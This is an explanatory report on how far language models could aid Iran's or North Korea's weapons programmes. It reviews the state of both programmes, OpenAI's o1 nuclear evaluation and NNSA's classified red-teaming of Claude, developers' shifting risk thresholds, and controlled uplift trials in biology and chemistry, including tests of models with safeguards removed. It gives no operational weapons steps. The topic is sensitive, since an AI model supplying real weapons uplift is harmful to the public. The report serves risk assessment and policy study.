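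Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official who worked on non-proliferation, expected the killings only to cause a delay, because the blueprints would survive and less qualified substitutes would eventually finish the work. The earlier assassinations support this view, since Iran still went from 20% enrichment to 60% within months of Fakhrizadeh's death. But enrichment was a large industrial programme that did not depend on a few weapons specialists.

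There is little public evidence that AI could now replace the lost experts. American intelligence agencies expect AI to help with weapons design in general, but they don't claim that it can replace a dead Iranian scientist. Anthropic has set a threshold for models that could stand in for a leading specialist, but it excludes nuclear weapons, and it reflects the company's concern about a capability rather than evidence that a model has it.

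The claim is plausible for part of an expert's job. A model can teach physics to a new recruit, check calculations and write ordinary engineering software. It can't supply experimental results that a scientist never wrote down. Some of the dead scientists were also valuable as managers whom the leadership trusted, which matters a great deal if Hymans is right about why programmes fail.

Iran might also value a model because it could reduce the number of people a weapons programme needs. Israel evidently knew where the scientists lived, so every new recruit is a possible informant and a possible target. A smaller programme would be harder to penetrate, even if the model did the work less well than the person it replaced.

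### North Korea's tests and arsenal

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices. Outsiders estimate the energy each one released, in kilotons, from how much the ground shook. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Date | What North Korea announced | Outside estimates of force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | A first nuclear test | Under 1 kiloton |
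| May 2009 | A more powerful device | A few kilotons |
| February 2013 | A smaller and lighter device | Roughly 6 to 16 kilotons |
| January 2016 | A hydrogen bomb, which most experts doubted | Roughly 7 to 10 kilotons |
| September 2016 | A standardised warhead for missiles | Roughly 10 to 25 kilotons |
| September 2017 | A hydrogen bomb for long-range missiles | About 50 to 250 kilotons |

North Korea's first nuclear test was probably a partial failure, since the country had reportedly told China to expect about 4 kilotons. Its designers then had five more tests over eleven years to find out what they had got wrong. They could not have got those results from a library or a language model, and Iran's scientists have no comparable results.

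North Korea had foreign help, but it did much of the work itself. The Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor in the 1960s and trained North Korean scientists. North Korean engineers then built a larger reactor to make plutonium, mostly on their own and with the help of openly published foreign designs. The Khan network later provided centrifuge technology. In 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, an enrichment plant far more modern than he had expected. American agencies accuse North Korean hackers of stealing technical information to fill gaps in the weapons programmes, so the government evidently thinks it still has things to learn from others.

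Nobody outside North Korea knows how many nuclear weapons it has. In August 2026 Donald Trump put the number at 57. A day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers that the usual estimate was 80 to 120 (CNA, *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads*, 2026). He added that Seoul could not officially recognise the North as a nuclear-armed state (Yonhap, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

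The two figures may differ partly because people count different things. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough fissile material for up to 40 more. Counting only finished weapons gives a number close to Trump's, and counting the material as well gives one within Ahn's range. Inspectors left the country in 2009, so analysts have to estimate production from satellite images and then guess how much material goes into each weapon.

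North Korea's nuclear arsenal is almost certainly growing. *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (Van Diepen, 2026) describes rising uranium output. Shin Seung-ki, of South Korea's state defence research institute, said in a talk on 2 December 2026 that the number of usable warheads had increased considerably. *北 운용 핵탄두 상당히 증가* (Bae Ju-hyeon, 2026), a newspaper report on the talk, adds that Shin rated the warheads made under the previous five-year plan at seven to eight on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, between a prototype and early production. Kim Jong Un had inspected the country's warheads a week earlier, and *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) calls this the most significant such inspection since 2023.

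The quality of these weapons is less certain than their number. North Korea has flown missiles with the range to reach the whole United States, but it has not publicly shown that a warhead would survive re-entry at full range. It has also unveiled smaller warheads since its last nuclear test, so outsiders can't tell how well they would work. Better simulation would help North Korea more than it would help a programme that could test freely.

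### Chemical and biological weapons

The public evidence on chemical and biological weapons consists largely of American and South Korean assessments, which rarely give their sources. The allegations against North Korea are stronger than those against Iran. The US State Department assesses that North Korea has a national programme for offensive biological weapons, although in 1987 the country joined the treaty that bans them. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated North Korea's chemical weapons stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. North Korea never joined the chemical weapons treaty, and it denies having either kind of weapon.

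An attack in February 2017 supports some of this. Two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, Kim Jong Un's half-brother, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died. The United States formally concluded that North Korea was responsible. One killing shows that a state can obtain and use an agent, but not how large its stockpile is. There is no comparable public evidence for the biological claims. American intelligence agencies say that North Korea "probably" maintains the ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins, and that it is still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases.

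Iran belongs to both treaties. Iraq repeatedly attacked it with chemical weapons during their war in the 1980s, and Iran later admitted that it had been able to make chemical weapons itself towards the end of that war. It says it gave up this capability. The State Department accuses Iran of violating both treaties, including by developing drug-based agents for offensive use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* (2026). US intelligence agencies were more cautious about biological weapons, judging before the 2026 war that Iran had not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, which is a much weaker claim than that it has a weapon.

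In November 2026 Trump said there were indications that Iran was "looking at gases, looking at bio" because the strikes had closed off the nuclear route. He gave no evidence, according to International Business Times' *Trump Claims Iran Is Developing Biological Weapons* (2026). The claim isn't absurd, since chemical and biological weapons need smaller facilities than nuclear ones. But Trump was considering new strikes at the time, and the United States went to war in 2003 over such weapons in Iraq, which turned out not to exist.

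### Computing and AI research

Neither country is known to have trained a model close to the best American or Chinese ones. Training one takes a very large number of the most advanced AI chips, which American export controls deny to both countries, though smugglers can get smaller quantities through. The shortage matters less for weapons research than it seems to, because running a model that somebody else has trained takes far fewer chips.

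Iran has a larger research community than North Korea. Its universities publish thousands of papers on AI, and Sharif University of Technology and the University of Tehran have strong computer science departments, although many of their graduates emigrate. Iranian developers have mostly built on foreign open-weight models. PersianMind, from the University of Tehran, and Dorna, from an Iranian company's research centre, are both versions of Meta's Llama models with further training in Persian. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform it had developed with Sharif.

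Iran's publicly known computing power is modest, but that wouldn't prevent basic weapons work, because weapons designers in the 1960s had far less. Simorgh, a supercomputer that Iran unveiled in 2021, could do about half a quadrillion calculations per second. A single modern AI server can do more than that at the lower precision that language models use.

North Korea publishes much less. Hyuk Kim, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, surveyed its AI research in January 2024 and found work on wargaming, surveillance, the response to COVID-19 and nuclear reactor safety. Some of the researchers had worked with colleagues in China. The reactor paper shows that some North Koreans can apply machine learning to nuclear engineering, though it does not concern weapons. The country founded an AI research institute in 2013, and it has many skilled hackers and programmers, some of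 whom work abroad under false names.

Most North Koreans can't use the global internet, but the state can give access to anyone it chooses, and just one of those people could download an open-weight model and copy it onto a closed network. UN restrictions on teaching North Koreans advanced science don't prevent that. People linked to the Iranian and North Korean governments have also used American models directly, mostly for purposes other than weapons of mass destruction.

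Published research is a poor guide to secret work in either country, but it suggests that both have people who could install an open-weight model, train it further and connect it to other software. Most of the help discussed so far would require nothing more.

### What constrains each country

Iran's main constraint is the risk of detection. It has studied weapons design, knows how to enrich uranium, and probably still has much of the enriched uranium it made before the strikes. To build a weapon, it would have to recover that uranium and finish the remaining work in secret, with two governments ready to bomb it if they noticed. It has also lost its enrichment plants and experienced scientists, which slows the work and gives others more time to notice.

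The political decision is almost as important and harder to judge. American intelligence agencies thought Khamenei had the final say and had not ordered a weapon. His successors may conclude that a country with a bomb would not have been attacked, or that trying to build one would bring a third round of strikes. A language model affects that choice only indirectly, by making a quick, secret effort look a little more likely to work.

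North Korea decided long ago to build nuclear weapons, and detection no longer stops it, because its dozens of weapons can deter the kind of attack that Iran suffered. The size of its arsenal depends on how much fissile material it has, which a language model cannot supply. It is also held back by gaps in know-how, which limit the quality of its weapons, especially the reliability of small warheads and long-range missiles. If AI helps the nuclear programme, North Korea will probably get better weapons, or the same weapons sooner.

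For the older kinds of chemical and biological weapons, a lack of know-how is probably not the main obstacle for either country. Iran has more to lose than North Korea from being caught, and it is disputed whether Iran has decided to build such weapons.

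## What have tests of models on nuclear weapons questions found?

Nobody has published a good test of how much a language model could help Iran or North Korea build nuclear weapons. Such a test would give a model to experienced physicists and engineers, set them problems from the later stages of weapons work, and compare their progress with that of similar people who had no model. The fullest public account of testing a model on nuclear weapons questions dates from December 2024, when OpenAI evaluated its o1 model without using any secret information. The US government has tested other models in secret but does not publish the results.

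### OpenAI's evaluation of o1

AI developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model that describes their tests and results. The main nuclear evidence in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) comes from nine experts with backgrounds in industry and government, recruited by a senior member of the company's national security team. The experts studied OpenAI's risk scale, took a 20-question quiz on it, and then held free-form conversations with a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They were testing whether it could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon.

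The experts rated 32 of the 42 conversations Low risk and 10 Medium, on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. They had first rated four High, but other experts reviewed those and lowered them to Low or Medium. The released version of o1 refused all the prompts rated Medium or High, and OpenAI gave it an overall rating of Low.

For states, the ten Medium ratings matter more than the overall Low because weapons programmes employ existing experts. Under the framework OpenAI used in 2024, Medium meant that a model gave such experts meaningfully better help creating a known threat, while High covered similar help for people with only basic training. The released model received its Low rating partly because it refused requests, which matters little to a state with an open-weight model of similar ability. The ratings for about a quarter of the conversations therefore suggest that an unrestricted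 o1 might be of some use to a state's experts, although they don't show how much time it would save them.

None of this measured uplift, because the experts only judged each conversation and nobody compared people working with o1 to people working without it. The nine experts shared 42 conversations, an average of fewer than five each. OpenAI also describes a second review only for conversations first rated High or above, so the review was more likely to correct overestimates of the danger than underestimates.

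OpenAI also gave o1 two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. On 222 questions about nuclear engineering, the released o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20%. On 87 harder questions, meant to require expert and tacit knowledge, it scored 70%. That score is hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no human score for the nuclear questions, though it reports scientists' scores on several of its biology tests. Most topics in the harder set concerned radioactive sources or sabotage, which matter more to terrorists than to a government with its own nuclear industry. Only two topics, enrichment and improvised nuclear devices, were directly about nuclear weapons.

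Some critics thought the whole system card was unreliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the data didn't seem to come from the model OpenAI had released. He also thought o1 did so badly on many of the tests that OpenAI had probably failed to bring out its full abilities. If so, the scores understate what o1 could do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws in California and the European Union, now treats one-off tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

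The most serious limit, which OpenAI stated itself, is that it used no classified information or Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear weapons information. OpenAI therefore couldn't properly assess certain steps in making a weapon, and wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy, which owns the American weapons laboratories. As far as it could test, OpenAI believed that the released o1 "cannot meaningfully assist" with nuclear or radiological weapons. It doesn't name the steps it couldn't assess, but they are probably the later ones, which Iran never finished and North Korea is still trying to improve.

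### The government's secret tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile and works to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. Its experts can recognise a correct answer about a bomb. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that they had been "red-teaming" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April, which means trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Anthropic did not publish the findings, but it planned to share what it learned with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

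The pilot was due to end in February 2025. That August, Anthropic said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations.

Even Anthropic learns little about how its models perform on the nuclear tests run by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says the company runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and does not publish the results of NNSA's. To protect sensitive information, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company may not know which questions its models answered well. The results have informed Anthropic's safety measures, and the two organizations have also developed a classifier that flags concerning nuclear conversations. Anthropic might have built the classifier as a precaution whatever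 the tests found, so its existence doesn't establish that the testers found something worth blocking.

Someone who read only Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 4.6 could easily miss this gap and think the company had published evidence on whether the model could help a state build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold at the time for substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. That threshold covered all CBRN weapons, but the tests Anthropic describes in support were about biology. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and left nuclear weapons to NNSA. Anthropic admitted that the conclusion was less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on information limited its understanding of who might misuse the model and which abilities would help them.

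The Biden administration planned to do much more of this testing. Its *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) told the Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA, to try to develop rapid, systematic tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks within 120 days. The plan included classified tests that used Restricted Data.

NNSA's work with Anthropic then ran into an unrelated political dispute. After the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The order put the testing in doubt, because red-teaming a model requires using it. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of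 Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology, Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026).

Other government tests have mostly focused on dangers other than nuclear weapons. American and British government institutes jointly tested o1 in 2024 for its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In May 2026 NIST's AI centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, partly in classified settings, Cybersecurity Dive reported. NIST said its tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. In June Trump issued an executive order setting up a classified assessment that covers cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists'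 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). NNSA could be testing any of these companies' models for nuclear risks without announcing it.

### Nuclear risk in the companies' policies

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of the dangers it tests for most closely. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a "research category", which the company is still working out how to assess. Biological and chemical weapons are a "tracked category", which it measures at each covered release and prepares safeguards for.

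OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the same people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion nuclear weapons fail to meet, but measurability seems most likely. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations", which OpenAI doesn't have for nuclear weapons. Newness could also be a problem, since some states could build these weapons without AI. If a model proved dangerous in this area, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

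OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk fits Iran better than North Korea. It covers a model that could enable or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Iran would have to hide its work, but North Korea publishes photographs of its warheads, so a model that helped its engineers make them more reliable might not meet the definition.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the reasons more directly. It states that the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is considerable and classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that such work "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The framework sorts models into three tiers of CBRN capability, but the upper two mention only chemical and biological threats, so there is no obvious way to put a model in a higher tier for its nuclear ability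 alone.

Anthropic has gone in the same direction. It had removed nuclear weapons from its weapons thresholds by the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The rewrite took effect three days before Trump's order, so the order doesn't explain the change. The broader threshold for automated research is a weak substitute, because Anthropic currently assesses it only by what its models do for AI research.

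Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company chooses which dangers to concentrate on by considering how much damage is likely, whether AI clearly adds to the danger, how common or harmful similar attacks have been, and whether anyone would get early warning. Nuclear weapons rank high for potential damage but lower on the other criteria, since programmes take years and have usually attracted attention long before a test. None of the four dangers in the February report was nuclear. The August 2026 edition covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

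OpenAI doesn't track nuclear risk, partly because it can't measure that risk well. Its regular tests at each release therefore cover other dangers, which can prolong the lack of evidence about nuclear risk.

### Low risk, or a risk nobody can measure?

The companies may have set nuclear weapons aside because models add little to the danger, or because the companies can't tell how much models add. OpenAI gives both reasons in the same paragraph.

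Work by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, supports the argument that the risk is low. In 2025, the forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops for AI and nuclear security specialists. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) concluded that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous nuclear knowledge. The specialists were more worried about AI speeding up existing threats than creating entirely new ones.

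But the workshops were about people stealing nuclear material from civilian sites or sabotaging the sites. They left out weapons development because progress would have been hard without classified information. A government that makes its own fissile material doesn't need to steal any. The Forum's conclusion is consistent with Libya's history, but it doesn't show whether a lack of knowledge would hold back a state that already has the material, as North Korea does and Iran may.

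The Forum found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful apart from the threat to particular sites, and suggested that testing the sites' security might be more useful than testing models. That makes sense against thieves, but the advice has the same limit, because security tests do nothing about a government that already controls the site and the material.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute with a background in nuclear safety, gives a different reason to think the risk is low. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. By this argument, if Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets, Claude can't reveal any, and Anthropic's promise to keep it from helping with a bomb is "security theater".

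Khlaaf is right that a model can't recite a document it has never seen, but a model that can reason and calculate may still get further than its sources. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment hadn't seen any secret documents, and they worked out a design that several officials considered a success. A model could also help with the ordinary engineering in a weapons programme, which isn't secret. A test that only looks for leaked secrets wouldn't show how much such help would matter.

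Nobody can do all three things a convincing test would require: use a model without restrictions, recognise a correct answer even when it is secret, and tell the public what they found.

| Who tests | Use of an unrestricted model | Can they check secret details? | Can they publish the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Yes | No | Yes |
| NNSA | Yes, if a company provides one | Yes | Very little |
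| Outside experts without security clearances | Mostly open-weight models | No | Yes |
| Outside experts with clearances | Mostly open-weight models | Some can | Only what the government allows |

A company couldn't solve this problem by hiring retired weapons designers. They might recognise a good answer, but the law would stop them from explaining to uncleared colleagues why it was good. The company would have a rating without the reasons for it, much as Anthropic now has metrics from NNSA.

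Even a score on its own could be sensitive. If NNSA announced that a model was usually right about one kind of weapons problem, a foreign team would learn that it could trust the model's answers. That would give NNSA a reason to withhold alarming results. It could hardly publish only the reassuring ones, because people would then infer that the unpublished results were alarming. The secrecy is therefore poor evidence either way about whether the tests found anything.

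The Frontier Model Forum hopes to design nuclear evaluations that avoid sensitive information. Such tests could measure how well a model handles the calculations, software and engineering that a weapons programme shares with civilian industry. They would improve on what is public now, and they could include a comparison group, which OpenAI's test of o1 lacked. But someone would still have to judge how much time good engineering help saves a weapons programme, and most of the people best placed to judge that can't discuss it in public.

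The low-risk explanation is fairly convincing for a country that has no fissile material and little industry. It is much weaker for North Korea, and for Iran if it can reach its uranium, because public tests leave out most of the work these countries have left to do. OpenAI's 2024 results don't rule out that models at the time could give experts modest help, and the best models are now far more capable than o1 was.

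## What do chemical and biological uplift studies show, and do they apply to state programmes?

Among weapons-related fields, only chemistry and biology have published controlled trials of uplift, which compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet. These trials are much better evidence than anything public on nuclear weapons. But most concern biology, and nearly all the participants were novices or scientists who had never worked on weapons. Applying the results to Iran or North Korea therefore requires a further argument about how these participants differ from a government's experts.

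### The first trials

RAND published one of the earliest trials in January 2024. Teams of three planned a hypothetical biological attack, and each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from 2023. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the groups, meaning that any gap was small enough to be explained by chance. The comparison involved only a dozen teams, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models.

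OpenAI reported a larger experiment with GPT-4 the same month, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone answered written questions, and half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The two gains also aren't really comparable, because the experts had a version of GPT-4 that would answer questions the students' version might refuse. The experts' larger gain therefore may not mean that models help trained people more.

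Both trials tested models that are now badly out of date. The trials remain useful mainly as a starting point, because later ones with a similar design got different results.

### Better written plans

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4 contained far fewer critical failures than the control group's. Their average score was about two and a half times as high, according to the Claude 4 system card.

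Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stronger protections. They also criticise such trials for having only eight to ten participants. Their own study gave 57 novices, 47 of whom had a scientific background, eight kinds of computer-based biology problem. The longest took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

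On four of the eight problem sets, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had no AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, so the novices were failing to find the models' best answers or to believe them.

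The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology lab procedure as non-experts with only the internet. The report broadly summarises the institute's work on many AI risks, so outsiders can't assess the trial as easily as they could from a full scientific paper.

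By 2025, models could help amateurs write much better plans, but none of these trials required anyone to carry one out.

### Novices in a real laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a longer piece of biological work with both beneficial and harmful uses. They received goals but no instructions on how to reach them.

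Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

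Those figures don't rule out a large effect, because so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was larger and statistically significant, but that analysis leaves out those who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups.

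The researchers then combined the five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that language models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, and a larger share of them than of those without completed each of 21 of the 22 recorded steps.

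The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, and a biosecurity charity funded the trial. A null result suits the companies, but Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants began, which left little room to pick a convenient one afterwards. The more serious limit is that the participants mostly used models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger.

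### Why a better plan may not help at the bench

Graders can give a good mark to a plan that is mostly right, but an experiment usually fails if any essential step is wrong. Suppose a job has ten steps and a worker has an 80% chance of getting each one right. A written plan of that quality would get a good mark, but the worker would finish the job in only about one attempt in nine.

Novices also have trouble noticing which steps are wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often gave incorrect answers on the task that required the most design work. Participants with access to models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. An experienced biologist might have caught some of those errors before ordering.

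Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, even though 60% of the model group uploaded pictures for their models to analyse. By the eighth week, the model group thought less of their models than they had in the second, while the people without models had become more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude in a 2024 laboratory pilot, but there were only eight participants, and all of them also did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks.

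Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. One of their cases, a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill alone. But building a bomb is a different problem from making a biological weapon, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

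The basic skills were never much of an obstacle for a state, because it already employs people who have them. The trial resembled a state programme more than a lone attacker's in one respect, since the organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials. Most of the amateurs who took part failed even with these resources.

### Trials with scientists

Anthropic has also run trials with people closer to those a government would employ. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic reported that the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better than six who had only the internet. None of them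 produced a complete protocol.

Ten other biologists used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged 6.6 failures, more than the 5.6 averaged by an earlier group using the even older Opus 4.5. The groups were small and the conditions differed slightly, so a difference of one failure probably means very little. The difference between Mythos Preview and the internet alone is more convincing, but it can't be estimated precisely with only six people in the control group.

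Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test Mythos Preview on weapons scenarios. The median specialist judged that it saved an expert meaningful time, and none thought it matched a world-leading expert. With the model's help, the specialists could consistently produce scenarios they considered largely feasible. In a separate trial, ten biologists with doctorates but without the specialists' background could not produce a convincing scenario. This suggests that the model couldn't make up for the expertise the biologists lacked. It doesn't show that the model helped the specialists more, because they presumably had much of that expertise already.

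There is much less evidence on chemistry. When Anthropic tested its next large model, Claude Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, and Anthropic rated the typical benefit as moderate. Their plans still had practical problems of physics and scale that the model couldn't solve. Across Anthropic's chemistry tests, users with more expertise benefited more from the model.

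In a defensive exercise, six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist outperformed all the teams that had one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

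If that estimate is right, the teams worked about 36 times as fast. But no team did the exercise without AI, so the figure depends on the graders' judgement, and the result was again a written plan. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists and a later model, Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had them. Anthropic concluded that generalists could largely make up for their missing expertise, and that specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems the model had missed.

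### How Anthropic's threshold moved away from states

Anthropic has changed its mind several times about how to define dangerous help for people who already have expertise. Its upper weapons threshold has had three main wordings since March 2025:

| Wording | Who gets the help | How much help | How destructive the weapon could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift | No level given |
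| February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Significant help | Far worse than COVID-19 |
| Since May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Enough to replace scarce, world-leading specialists | As bad as COVID-19, or worse |

The first wording covers most of what a state might want from a model, including finishing years sooner. Under the current wording, finishing sooner may not count if the programme already had the specialists and the model only sped up their work.

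Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the latest change. It admitted in April 2026 that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" because they made everyone more productive. A good search engine might have met that standard too. But the new test excludes large increases in speed as well as trivial ones.

Soon after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. Under the March 2025 wording, that would have been a strong reason to judge that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

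Anthropic's lower threshold concerns known kinds of weapon and people with only basic technical training. The company treats its strongest models as having reached this threshold because it can't confidently show that they haven't. The two thresholds measure different things, and a model that has reached only the lower one can still be useful to a government.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones, according to a news summary on Webull. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its models might give significant uplift to the relevant people without meeting the new threshold. The company raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low" after finding that its biological filters had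 not been running on some contractors' conversations.

"Low" refers to the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on much more than what a model can do. Somebody has to try to build the weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives Anthropic's estimates for new weapons: a 1% to 10% chance that any given actor tries to build one, a 1% to 10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a successful weapon is used. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.2% per decade for each actor, or 2% for about ten actors, which is also Anthropic's high-end estimate.

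Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, given how often large countries have tried to build biological weapons. That seems right for the first figure, at least if the actors are governments, since the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, Japan, Iraq and South Africa had such programmes. But many began before the treaty banning biological weapons, so the historical rate may overstate how likely a government is to start one today.

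The Risk Report also assumes that AI makes little difference to a well-resourced group seeking known weapons, because such a group could build them anyway. Mowshowitz objects that making something much easier still matters. If American assessments of North Korea's programmes are correct, a model wouldn't give the country its first chemical or biological weapon, but could still save its scientists time.

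### From novices to a state's experts

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, gives the best reasons to doubt that more information would transform a state's programme. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists. It argues that money, equipment and documents were not enough, because bioweapons programmes depend on teams that work together for years and pass on practical skill.

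The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning it. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, secrecy made it much less productive than its size suggests. Managers divided the work among institutes and limited what each could learn from the others, so scientists couldn't build on their colleagues' experience. When one plant had to take over a product from an older site, it needed experienced people from that site and several years of adjustment, as well as written procedures.

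Iraq began a biological weapons programme in the 1970s, abandoned it after a few years and started again in the 1980s. It had oil money and scientists with foreign training. But the work was fragmented, and managers under pressure from Saddam Hussein's government wanted quick results. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had crude biological weapons.

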